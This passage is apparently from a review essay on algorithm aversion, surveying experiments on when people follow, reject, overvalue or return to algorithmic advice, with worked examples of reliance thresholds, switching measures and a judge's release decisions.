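*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that people measured an AI's error against what they expected from a human. This is evidence against the explanation that people reject algorithms because machines fall short of their expectations. If that were the reason, an AI that did worse than people expected it to should have lost users on that basis alone.

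According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed nearly the opposite in 1986, that people expect algorithms to err and believe humans can be perfect. The airline guesses don't fit this idea, at least for people who haven't yet seen the model forecast. The idea fits better after they have seen it, when they may decide that the model has shown its limits while they could still improve. Dietvorst suggested to Chicago Booth that people may think a machine-learning program is more likely than a fixed one to become nearly perfect, even if they have seen identical records from both. Einhorn's idea would be much less appealing if it made no difference whether people thought a program could improve.

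People may also never compare the algorithm with themselves. In a study that Chicago Booth describes in another article, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. A Rock–Paper–Scissors player who hopes to win half her rounds would reject the program on these grounds, because following it wins only about a third of them. She doesn't apply the same goal to her own moves, which win even fewer rounds.

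One explanation is that people treat their own judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough to replace it. If so, an algorithm would benefit from being the default, because people would then ask whether their own judgement was good enough to override it. If people abandoned a default algorithm as readily as they now decline an optional one, this explanation would be wrong.

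### When a draw counts against the program

In Rock–Paper–Scissors, a draw is the closest outcome to a small miss, since it is worth one point less than a win. The square-root rule gives a felt loss of 0 for a win, 1 for a draw and 1.41 for a loss. The step from a win to a draw should therefore matter more than the step from a draw to a loss.

In the experiment by Gill and colleagues, players who had followed the program reacted roughly like this. The difference between a win and a draw affected their next decision more than the difference between a draw and a loss. Players who had rejected the advice reacted only to the difference between a draw and a loss. Players seem to have wanted wins when they followed the program, but to have been content with a draw when they relied on themselves.

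This is probably the best evidence in the data that people held the program to a stricter standard, but it is fragile. The article reports no test of whether the two steps differed reliably for followers, and the contrast between followers and rejecters disappeared when the opponent was a second copy of the program. In that set, a draw rather than a win made followers 11 percentage points more likely to reject the next advice and rejecters 11 points less likely to reject again, so a draw counted about equally against following the advice and rejecting it.

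### How much is left for the algorithm

People who give their own opinion extra weight, a tendency psychologists call *egocentric discounting*, will reject some good advice whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. A common explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own view but see only the adviser's conclusion. Logg and colleagues found this discounting even among people who preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's. The participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's.

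*Self-serving evaluation* means judging evidence about oneself more leniently, for instance by attributing successes to skill and failures to bad luck. Unlike egocentric discounting, it depends on results, so it should appear only after people have seen how they did.

Participants in the number-machine experiment probably overrated themselves. Even when the model was exactly right half the time, 49% bet on themselves. Nobody could expect to be exactly right more often than the model, because chance decided whether each answer moved up or down, so a taste for exact answers can't explain these bets. Across both versions, participants' average error in practice was 1.77, against 1 for the model, and only 11 of the 501 did better than the model. Participants may have hoped to improve, but their average error in the paid round was still 1.67. The experiment doesn't show whether they overrated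 themselves by excusing their errors.

Self-serving evaluation doesn't explain some other results well. For example, the Rock–Paper–Scissors players didn't credit themselves for wins, and the insulin patients reacted more strongly to their own mistakes than to the algorithm's. Researchers could test the explanation directly by showing people their own earlier forecasts labeled as a program's. If people judged those errors as leniently as errors they knew were their own, self-serving evaluation couldn't explain the leniency.

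Comparing an algorithm with a human adviser helps show which part of the reaction is specific to algorithms. Before people have seen any errors, they can favour the algorithm, as Logg and colleagues' participants did when guessing a person's weight from a photograph. After errors, the evidence points slightly the other way. In the 2015 MBA experiments, confidence in the model fell by 0.32 points more than confidence in oneself, but by only 0.12 points more than confidence in a stranger. At face value, a little over a third of the 0.32-point gap is specific to algorithms, and the rest reflects the difference between how people judge themselves and how they judge a stranger.

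That fraction is very rough because the two figures come from separate experiments, and either could be off by chance. The true fraction could be anywhere from close to zero to well over half. Plain dislike of algorithms probably contributes little to it, because Antoniou found no general preference for human answers.

### Regret and blame

People feel regret when they compare an outcome with what a different choice would have brought. They feel disappointment when they compare it with what would have happened in luckier circumstances. Regret could raise the bar for an algorithm if following its bad advice hurts more than rejecting its good advice. Call these two amounts of regret F and R. A person who wants to keep her expected regret low should follow the advice only if the chance that it is right is greater than

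F / (F + R)

If F is one and a half times R, the algorithm must be right more than 60% of the time, even if the person's own choice would be right only 40% of the time.

Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine themselves in three stories, about buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. The advice came from an AI algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. The person in the story either followed the advice or rejected it, and every story ended badly. In the ticket story, the adviser recommends waiting. A buyer who waits sees the price rise from 542 to 778 złoty. A buyer who rejects the advice pays 778 and then sees the price fall to 542.

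Regret was similar in all four groups. On a five-point scale, it averaged 4.10 after people followed the algorithm's bad advice and 3.93 after they rejected its good advice. If we measure regret as the distance from the bottom of the scale, the formula gives a bar of about 51%, barely higher than an even chance. But the study could have missed a larger effect because the scale was unreliable. The answers to its two questions, which should measure the same thing, agreed poorly, with a reliability between 0.26 and 0.51, while researchers usually want at least 0.7.

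Participants also rated how willing they would be to take the same source's advice next time. Their ratings averaged 3.75 out of 5 after rejecting good advice and 1.95 after following bad advice. This was a separate question, so the weakness of the regret scale doesn't undermine the result. But anyone who learns from results would rather return to an adviser who was right, as in the first case, than to one who was wrong, as in the second. This confound is unavoidable with two options and only bad endings, because the advice must have been wrong if the person followed it and right if she rejected it. Stories with good endings would help to separate the effect of following or rejecting the advice from the effect of its being right or wrong.

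On average, participants who imagined having wrongly rejected advice leaned towards taking it next time, which if anything counts against the idea that people excuse their own rejections. In contrast, most Rock–Paper–Scissors players who lost after rejecting advice rejected it again. However, it is easier to promise to change after reading a story than to change during a game.

The participants also did not single out the algorithm for its errors. Overall, their willingness to return was 3.00 for the expert and 2.71 for the algorithm. The difference was only 0.18 after bad advice, which was not significant, and 0.39 after good advice. If the participants had been unusually hard on algorithms for erring, the difference should have been larger after bad advice.

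Fear of blame might still matter at work. Stachowicz and Idzikowska cite research by Aschauer and colleagues (2023), who suggest that managers may be more inclined to share responsibility with a human adviser than with an algorithm. A manager who can't point to an expert when a decision goes wrong may want stronger evidence before following an algorithm's advice. This explanation would fail if managers were just as reluctant to follow it when nobody else could learn what they had decided. It also does little to explain the choices of the Rock–Paper–Scissors players, who had no boss to answer to.

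### Fear of betrayal

*Betrayal aversion* is a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, beyond any money lost. Products can trigger it as well as people. Kormylo describes an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which people chose between two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. Only 32.6% chose the second, although it was almost twice as safe.

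Kormylo therefore predicted that people would also use an algorithm less if it might betray them. He tested this in an early version of *Till Tech Do Us Part*, in which 275 people played 40 rounds of an investment game. In each round, they either made their own investment decision or left it to an adviser. For some participants, the adviser was a business student the experimenter introduced on a video call, and for others it was an algorithm. Both based their advice on the same rule. After ten rounds, one group learned that the adviser would occasionally invest too much on purpose, because its interests differed from theirs. Another group learned that the adviser would occasionally make an accidental error, and a third received no warning.

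The warning about betrayal reduced use of the human adviser by about 16 percentage points. The warning about accidental errors did not reduce it, so participants seem to have minded the motive more than the likely loss. The betrayal warning did not significantly reduce use of the algorithm. In a second experiment with university students, it reduced use of the human adviser by 12%, which was not significant at the usual level, but the effect was again significantly weaker for the algorithm.

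Betrayal aversion therefore seems to help algorithms compete with human experts. It doesn't explain why people would prefer their own judgement to an algorithm's, since participants could have invested for themselves and were no more likely to do so after the warning. They might react differently to an algorithm whose owner openly profits from bad advice. If they used it less than an equally inaccurate algorithm whose owner had nothing to gain, betrayal would again be a possible reason for rejecting its advice.

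## How persistent rejection compares with over-reliance and under-reliance

Someone who keeps rejecting an algorithm's advice may be right to do so. If she judges better than the algorithm, rejecting its advice gives her a better chance of being right every time. To tell whether people rely on an algorithm too much or too little, we need to know how often they should follow it.

### A benchmark for disagreements

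Suppose an algorithm gets 80% of two-answer questions right, a person gets 70% right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 380 out of 1,000 questions. The algorithm is right on 240 of those and the person on 140, so the algorithm is right in 63% of disagreements.

A person who always follows the algorithm therefore gets 63% of the disagreements right. She might think it more sensible to follow it only 63% of the time, since it is wrong in the other cases. But if she can't tell which cases those are and has to pick at random, the share she gets right is

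(0.63 × 0.63) + (0.37 × 0.37) = 0.53

So knowing that the algorithm sometimes errs is no reason to reject its advice now and then.

Someone who rejects half of the advice that contradicts her, roughly as the Rock–Paper–Scissors players did, would be right in 50% of these disagreements. Her average would be the same whether her rejections were consecutive or scattered. Persistence matters more when circumstances change. If the algorithm's accuracy fell to 60%, it would be right in only 39% of disagreements. A person who kept following it would then be relying on it too much, while one who had always rejected it would be making the right decision without having learned anything.

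*Under-reliance* means rejecting advice when following it has the better expected result. *Over-reliance* means following advice when the person's own judgement, or a check, has the better expected result. Many researchers instead define both by whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, the person who always follows the algorithm over-relies on it in 140 of the 380 disagreements, although she had no way to do better. Judging her by whether the advice was right repeats the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in their students.

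The two standards come closer together when people can partly tell good advice from bad. Suppose our person feels sure of her answer in 100 of the 380 disagreements and is right in 80 of those. In the other 280, she is right 60 times. She should reject the advice when she feels sure and follow it otherwise, because she would then be right in 300 of the 380 disagreements, or 79%. If she followed the algorithm every time, she would be over-relying on it in the 100 cases where she had good reason to trust herself.

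### Counting good and bad switches

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that record both kinds of success. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. Both measures require people to answer before they see the advice and again afterwards.

Among the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, *relative AI reliance* is the share in which she ended up with the right answer. Among the cases in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share in which she kept her answer. The table applies both measures to the 380 disagreements.

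| What the person does | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Disagreements she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 0% | 63% |
| Follows 63% of the time at random | 63% | 37% | 53% |
| Follows unless she feels sure | 92% | 57% | 79% |
| Follows half of the good advice and rejects 80% of the bad | 50% | 80% | 61% |
| Never follows | 0% | 100% | 37% |

The two measures add up to 100% for anyone who follows the advice without regard to its quality. A higher total means a person can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but it doesn't guarantee a better result. The person in the fourth row has a total of 130%, yet she gets slightly fewer disagreements right than someone who follows the advice blindly, because she rejects too much good advice.

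An intervention can also easily improve one measure while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), some participants saw explanations that included example cases. Their relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher than that of people whose explanations only pointed out features of the case. Their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who had no explanation. The ranges are wide, but the examples seem to have made people more willing to follow advice, whether it was good or bad.

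Neither measure uses the order of the decisions, so a person who rejects ten recommendations in a row can get the same figures as one who spreads ten rejections over a month. To detect persistence, researchers have to look at what people do next, as Gill and colleagues did.

### When people follow too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's prompts instead of checking for oneself. In an early experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people working without it. Some also acted on wrong prompts that the gauges contradicted. Checking the gauges would have prevented these errors, so they count as over-reliance even by the expected-result standard if checking took little effort.

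Researchers sometimes cite algorithm appreciation as further evidence that people trust machines too much. Logg and colleagues found it in tasks where one might expect people to prefer human advice. Participants who predicted the chart positions of songs gave identical advice a weight of 37% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 21% when they thought it came from other people. For predictions of how attractive or funny one stranger would find another, the weights were 38% and 26%. The researchers asked 119 academics, recruited largely through a society for the study of judgement, to guess the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected human advice to get 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's.

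But people can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still under-rely on it. In a further experiment with 671 people, some learned that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people. Someone who wants to be accurate should move their own estimate about halfway towards a single person's and almost all the way towards an average of 314. Participants moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. They relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but fell much further short of how far they should have moved towards it.

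Better evidence that people can overvalue an algorithm comes from *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), in which people had to pay for advice. In the first experiment, 311 students in Osaka looked at charts of share prices and forecast the price 30 days later. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error reduced that by one. Before making their final forecasts, the students named the most they would pay for advice, from 0 to 10 points. The computer then drew a random price for the advice on each chart, and students bought the advice at that price if it was no higher than their limit. Students who named a limit above what the advice was worth to them therefore risked buying it at a loss.

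Students offered an algorithm's forecasts were willing to pay 4.97 points on average, compared with 4.21 for the average forecast of professional analysts and 3.02 for that of other students. Once they had the advice, they moved their own forecasts about 80% of the way towards those of the algorithm or the analysts, but only 57% of the way towards those of other students. Yet the algorithm's forecasts were the least accurate of the three. Students who received them improved by 0.07 points per chart, compared with 0.50 points on charts where they received no advice. After paying for the advice, they were about 3 points worse off per chart.

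Participants might have had too little chance to learn, since they got feedback only after finishing a whole set of charts, and those who bought no advice never saw how good it was. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 201 people, who saw after each of 20 rounds how accurate the advice was and what it would have earned them, whether or not they had bought it. The amount they would pay for the algorithm's advice fell by only about 0.04 points per round. In the last ten rounds, they were still overpaying, even though the advice's benefit was no longer distinguishable from zero, partly because their own forecasts had improved by nearly 2 points.

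Like persistent rejecters, these participants repeated a losing decision even though the feedback showed them the loss. They offered more for the algorithm's advice after it had made their forecasts more accurate, but they did not adjust their offers to what they had left after paying for it. Hanaki and colleagues found that people also overpaid for the analysts' advice. In the second experiment people moved further towards the analysts' forecasts than towards the algorithm's, so their willingness to pay for the algorithm's advice doesn't show a special faith in algorithms.

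More recent AI systems can explain their advice in ordinary language, but in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) these explanations did not measurably help people reject wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations did raise the overall rate of appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But their effect on how often people followed the advice didn't differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. If people become slightly more willing to follow all advice, and most of it is right, they will make better decisions overall without getting better at spotting errors.

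Whether failing to override 60% of wrong advice counts as severe over-reliance depends on what the participants could have known. If the advice was usually right and its errors were hard to recognise, many of them made a reasonable decision even though the advice turned out to be wrong.

People who look at the evidence behind an answer are better placed to recognise errors than people who read only the AI's explanation, because the explanation comes from the same system as the answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who expressed more trust in the system followed its advice more often (correlation 0.43) and used its explanations more often (correlation 0.26). Those who used the evidence tended to express less trust. Looking at the evidence may have made them more critical, or critical people may have been more likely to look, but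 the correlations don't show which.

### When people adopt an algorithm and overrule it

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* gives an example of people who wanted an algorithm's help and then rejected much of its advice. Pairs of participants acted as rival firms that sold the same product to 60 computerised customers. The customers would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were equal. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. If one charged 3 instead, it earned 180 and its rival earned nothing.

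The algorithm had learned a simple strategy in simulations. It charges 4 as long as both firms do. After one of them undercuts, it charges 1 until both have charged 1 in the same round, and then it returns to 4. Undercutting doesn't pay against this strategy. A firm that undercuts earns 180 in the first round and 30 in the second, for a total of 210, but it would have earned 240 by charging 4 in both rounds.

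At the start of each of five games, participants chose whether to use the algorithm. When using it meant handing over every price decision, they adopted it 53% of the time on average. When they could override its recommendations, adoption was 29 percentage points higher. Those who adopted it with this option often overrode it. Depending on the game, they followed a recommendation to charge 4 in only 50% to 79% of cases, and they charged more than the algorithm recommended in 32% to 43% of cases when it recommended 1.

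When both firms had adopted the algorithm but could override it, their overrides reduced each firm's earnings to about 69 per round, from the 120 it would have earned if both had followed every recommendation. By the last game, the average market price was about 2.2, lower than the 3.1 among participants who never had access to an algorithm.

As a pair, these participants clearly under-relied on the advice, but it's harder to say whether each individual did. A participant who expects her rival to undercut her will earn nothing by following a recommendation to charge 4, so she may do better to reject it. Overriding a recommendation to charge 1 is harder to defend. If the rival charges 1, the participant earns 30 by following the recommendation and nothing by charging 4, which also delays the return to high prices. She earns more by charging 4 only if the rival also charges 4.

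*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* suggests that participants accepted the algorithm in principle but rejected particular recommendations that looked costly. The experiment did not test these motives separately, but it does show that how often people adopt an algorithm is a poor guide to how often they follow it.

Whether people accept an algorithm's advice can also depend on what it recommends. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* combines two experiments, a field study and interviews about how experts evaluate investments with the help of AI. The AI's advice significantly changed the experts' evaluations when it recommended against investing, but not when it recommended investing. The experts thought that an AI could use explicit facts well, but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to write down. One bad fact can be enough to rule out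 an investment, so they believed the AI could be right to advise against it. They thought it would need both kinds of knowledge to approve one. They took a recommendation to invest as a reason to examine the case again, focusing on what the AI might have missed.

These experts may over-rely on advice not to invest and under-rely on advice to invest. Imagine an expert who would approve 50 out of 100 proposals by herself. The AI disagrees with her on 30, advising against 15 that she likes and in favour of 15 that she dislikes. If she accepts only the negative advice, she follows half of the advice that contradicts her, which looks balanced, but she approves only 35 proposals, when she or the AI alone would have approved 50. That caution may be justified if the AI is bad at judging when to invest. The experts didn't treat advice from people this way, so a general dislike of losses is unlikely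 to explain the pattern.

### Why the findings need not conflict

People in these studies seem to trust algorithms too much, too little, or both at once. Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from what the researchers asked participants to do.

People who have already chosen an answer must give it up to follow advice that contradicts it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 had people make decisions in several steps and only 4 showed the advice from the start, with some studies doing both. A user who gets a warning from a machine, or asks a chatbot a question she hasn't thought about, has no first answer to give up. Studies that ask for a first answer may therefore underestimate over-reliance in everyday use. They can't easily avoid asking for one, because researchers need it to measure good and bad switches.

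A first choice can't explain every rejection of an algorithm's advice. In the pricing experiment, the recommended price was already in the box when participants decided, so following it took less effort than overriding it, yet they still often overrode it.

The effort of checking matters too. A check is worth making if

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error

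is greater than the cost of the check. Take a bookkeeper whose program sorts invoices. An error costs €50, checking an invoice takes €2 worth of her time, and a check reveals 90% of errors. If the program is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves €0.90 on average, so she should accept its answers unchecked. If it is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves €4.50, and skipping it is over-reliance.

The bookkeeper may not know which program she has. Denrell's argument that people correct their overestimates depends on their seeing the results of what they use. If nobody checks the invoices, she can overrate the program for years, just as a doctor who ignores a program's warnings can go on underrating it.

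Whether people can see an algorithm's errors also matters. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) found that algorithm appreciation can coexist with a harsher reaction to the algorithm's errors. Their participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, then received advice supposedly from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In two experiments the advice was always correct, and people generally gave it more weight when they thought it came from the algorithm, especially on hard questions.

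In a third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave bad advice about 11 percentage points less weight than good advice when it seemed to come from the crowd, and more than 14 points less when it seemed to come from the algorithm. So they penalised the algorithm slightly more for the same error, but they had given it more weight to begin with. The published estimates imply that its bad advice still got a little more weight than the crowd's bad advice. People can therefore penalise an algorithm more for errors and still follow its bad advice more than a human's.

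Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated part of the 2015 airline task with people who had seen no forecasts. When participants could bet on an algorithm or on another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), but participants were more confident in themselves (2.86) than in another participant (2.53). The same study included 70 forecasting professionals who worked in US national security. They gave little weight to advice from either people or the algorithm, so their under-reliance was not specific to algorithms.

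### One judge, both faults

A person can also rely too much on an algorithm in one case and too little in the next because its advice changes what an error would cost her. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this with a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The judge makes a mistake if she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, at a cost of c₁, or releases someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear, at a cost of c₂. She should release the defendant if the chance of trouble is no greater than

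c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If jailing someone needlessly costs 1 and releasing the wrong person costs 3, she should release defendants whose risk is at most 25%.

A recommendation properly affects her estimate of the risk, because it contains information. McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal cost for errors she makes against the algorithm's advice. If she releases someone it advised her to jail, and he commits a crime, she may face an audit or public anger. Call this extra cost d₂. When the algorithm recommends jail, her limit for releasing someone falls to

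c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d₂)

With d₂ at 2, the limit is about 17%. She will jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 20% after considering the algorithm's information, even though releasing him has the better expected result.

There may also be an extra cost, d₁, if she jails someone against a recommendation to release him and he would have caused no trouble. Her limit after such a recommendation rises to

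(c₁ + d₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + d₁)

With d₁ at 1, that is 40%, so she will release defendants with a risk of 30% whom she should jail. In both cases she follows the algorithm too much. The model can't produce under-reliance, because it only adds a penalty for errors she makes when she goes against the advice.

Explaining under-reliance requires an assumption that is not in the original model. Suppose the judge suffers more if she releases someone on the algorithm's advice and he commits a crime, perhaps because the newspapers will say that she let a machine decide. Suppose also that nobody minds if she overrules a recommendation to release, so d₁ is zero. If the extra penalty is 1, her limit after a recommendation to release becomes 1 / (1 + 3 + 1), or 20%.

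| The algorithm recommends | Best limit for release | Limit in the original model | Limit with blame for trusting the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | 25% | 17% | 17% |
| Release | 25% | 40% | 20% |

Suppose two defendants each have a risk of 22% once the judge has considered everything she knows. She should release both. The algorithm recommends jail for the first, and she jails him because overruling it is risky for her. It recommends release for the second, but she jails him too because she doesn't want to be blamed for trusting it. She has over-relied on the advice in the first case and under-relied on it in the second, though her opinion of the algorithm was the same in both.

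In the original model, McLaughlin and Spiess show that decisions can improve if the algorithm gives no recommendation when it is least certain. The judge loses some information in those cases, but she can use her own without fear of contradicting the algorithm.

Unlike a switching threshold, which depends on the algorithm's record over time, the judge's limits depend on the risk in a single case. They can still make her seem to reject the algorithm persistently. If it recommends release for ten consecutive defendants whose risk is between 20% and 25%, she will reject its advice ten times, and an observer might conclude that she has given up on it. But if it recommends jail for an eleventh defendant in that range, she will follow its advice at once. Before calling such a run persistent rejection, a researcher would need to check whether the person rejects all of the algorithm's advice or only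 one kind. This is less of a worry in Rock–Paper–Scissors, where none of the three moves is safer than the others.

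## What brings people back to an algorithm they have rejected

People who have given up on a good algorithm might return to it if their reason for leaving no longer applied. Each attempt to win them back therefore tests an explanation for why they stayed away, such as habit or a lack of feedback.

Most of the experiments below start with new users, though, who have no earlier decision to reverse. What persuades them may not persuade someone who has already rejected the algorithm and who may also remember losing money by following it.

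### Letting people adjust the forecasts

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports four studies in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people change a statistical model's forecasts. In the first, 288 people forecast the percentiles of 20 high-school students on a maths test. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between using all of the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. Of these, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.

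The third study tested how much control over a model's forecasts people needed before they would choose to use it. Among 816 people who did the same task online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust them by only 2.

Money can't easily explain this. Someone who moved every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would have earned about four cents more on average. That might have persuaded people who were almost indifferent, but then a limit of 10 percentiles, worth up to five times as much, should have persuaded more of them. The result also doesn't fit the idea that people reject a model because its forecasts are too rarely exactly right, since a two-percentile change would seldom make one exactly right. People seem to want some say in the forecast,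 even if they can change it only slightly. An adjustable model is also easier to accept for someone with a high switching threshold, because she can adopt it without giving up her own judgement entirely.

How much a say in the algorithm reduces people's aversion depends on when they have it. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* repeats the comparison and adds a version in which people could influence the algorithm's design. This reduced aversion less than giving them a limited right to change its results.

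*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of control when 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals. The table shows that accuracy usually, but not always, improved when people used the algorithm more.

| Task | Chose a model they could not change | Chose a model they could change | More accurate than those who could not change it? |
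|---|---|---|---|
| Maths scores, laboratory | 32% | 76% (every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles) | Yes |
| Maths scores, laboratory | 32% | 73% (10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount) | Yes |
| Airline passengers (1,040 people) | 47% | 75% (every forecast, by up to 5 ranks) | Slightly, but not significantly |
| Airline passengers (1,040 people) | 47% | 77% (10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount) | No |
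| Maths scores, online | 47% | 68–71% (every forecast, by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentiles) | Yes |
| Bike rentals, Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% (every forecast, by up to 50 bikes) | Yes |

In the airline task, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount adopted the model more often, but they lost much of the benefit by making some large changes. Changing a forecast can also help. In the bike task, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions.

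The fourth study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey comes closer to the situation of someone who has turned against an algorithm. Its 818 participants made ten forecasts, learned how large their errors were and then chose a method for ten more. For the first ten, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, and the rest could adjust them. After the feedback, only those who could not adjust the forecasts became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it. For the second ten, 12% of this group chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust it.

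These participants had all seen their forecasts miss, but none had rejected the model, because the researchers chose the first method. So the study shows that control can keep people from abandoning a model, but it doesn't directly show that control can bring them back once they have.

People who could adjust the model were more tolerant of their results, although those results were, if anything, slightly worse. This tolerance is useful when the model is better than its user, but it could also lead people to keep using a model that is worse than its user for too long.

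### Forty rounds of feedback

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, tested whether people become more willing to use an algorithm when they repeatedly see what it would have earned them. In each of 40 rounds, 143 students in Wolfsburg predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, or left the prediction to an algorithm. They knew that the algorithm was right 70% of the time. Past prices had no useful pattern, so someone who relied on intuition would be right about half the time. Each correct prediction earned the student 50 cents, whether the student or the algorithm made it. After every round, the students saw their earnings so far and what they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

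In the first round, 72% of participants rejected the algorithm. They used it in 25% of decisions over the first five rounds, 42% over the next five and 51% over the last 20, when its use levelled off. If their own predictions were right half the time, the increase would have raised their success rate from about 55% to 60%. Using the algorithm every time would have given them 70%.

Many of these students returned to the algorithm after rejecting it. Of the 143, 79 used it more often in the last five rounds than in the first five, and only 17 used it less often. Each of the 79 must have rejected it at least once in the first five rounds, because a student who used it in all five could not have used it more often later.

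But the experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show how much of the change came from the feedback. Some students may have got tired of making predictions and handed more of them to the algorithm.

Students still rejected the algorithm in 49% of decisions in the last five rounds. Missing feedback can't explain this. Neither can thin evidence of the kind Rock–Paper–Scissors players had, because a student who guessed in all 40 rounds had at most about a 2% chance of outscoring the algorithm by luck.

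Filiz and colleagues conclude that just under half of the students still had no desire to use the algorithm, but the 49% is the share of decisions in which students rejected it, not the share of students. Half of the students may have rejected the algorithm every time, or all of them may have rejected it about half the time. Only the first would be persistent rejection. The second would look more like the mistake of rejecting advice now and then because it is sometimes wrong.

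### Finding out how good one is

Feedback can also drive people away from a good algorithm. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, asked 288 students in Osaka to forecast share prices from charts. Some had a good algorithm with an average error of 4.9%, and others a bad one with an average error of 18.4%. All knew their algorithm's average error.

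For each algorithm, one group went straight to the main task. A second group first made ten practice forecasts and saw their own errors, which averaged about 8%. A third saw their own errors and the algorithm's side by side. In one version of the main task, students made a forecast, saw the algorithm's and chose which to submit. The table shows how often they chose the algorithm's forecast.

| Before the main task | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
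|---|---|---|
| No practice | 62% | 48% |
| Saw their own errors | 48% | 20% |
| Saw their own errors and the algorithm's | 55% | 28% |

Students who had seen their own errors during practice relied less on both algorithms, including the one that was clearly better than they were. Tse and colleagues think that students without practice underestimated how well they would do, while the others learned from practice that they were better at the task than they had feared.

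This helps reconcile the result with the one from Wolfsburg. Students there seem to have overrated their own intuition at first, while those in Osaka underrated theirs. Experience could have corrected both views, making the Wolfsburg students more willing to use an algorithm and the Osaka students less willing. If so, this kind of feedback will mainly bring back people who rejected the algorithm because they overrated themselves.

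Still, a student who knows that her error is 8% and the algorithm's is 4.9% should choose the algorithm far more than 48% of the time. Relying less on the good algorithm didn't make the final forecasts significantly worse, possibly because practice had slightly improved the forecasts students made themselves.

The third group also provides a small test of the error asymmetry. Students in that group who had the good algorithm watched it miss by 5.9% on average in practice, worse than the figure they had been given. They didn't rely on it any less than students who had seen only their own errors.

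Students given the bad algorithm followed it too much. Those who had seen only their own errors would have been off by 6.6% if they had kept their first forecasts, but their final forecasts were off by 7.8%. Among students who had no practice, the error rose from 8.2% in the first forecasts to 10.3% in the final ones. Anything that made these students more willing to use the algorithm would have made their forecasts less accurate.

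All the participants were new users, so the experiment can't show how a comparison of records would affect someone who had already rejected the algorithm.

### After one bad forecast

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller studied how people respond when a good adviser starts badly. Participants played managers who had to predict a river's water level and stack sandbags to match. In each of ten rounds, they made a forecast, saw advice and could revise their forecast. The advice supposedly came from an algorithm for 42 participants and from a human expert for the other 45. The first piece of advice was terrible, and following it cost 30% of the starting budget, but the other nine pieces were good.

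The researchers did not detect a greater loss of influence for the algorithm than for the expert in the second round, as would be expected if people punish algorithms more than humans for errors. From the second round to the tenth, the weight people gave to advice rose by about 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert, or 0.32 after allowing for what participants had expected of their adviser.

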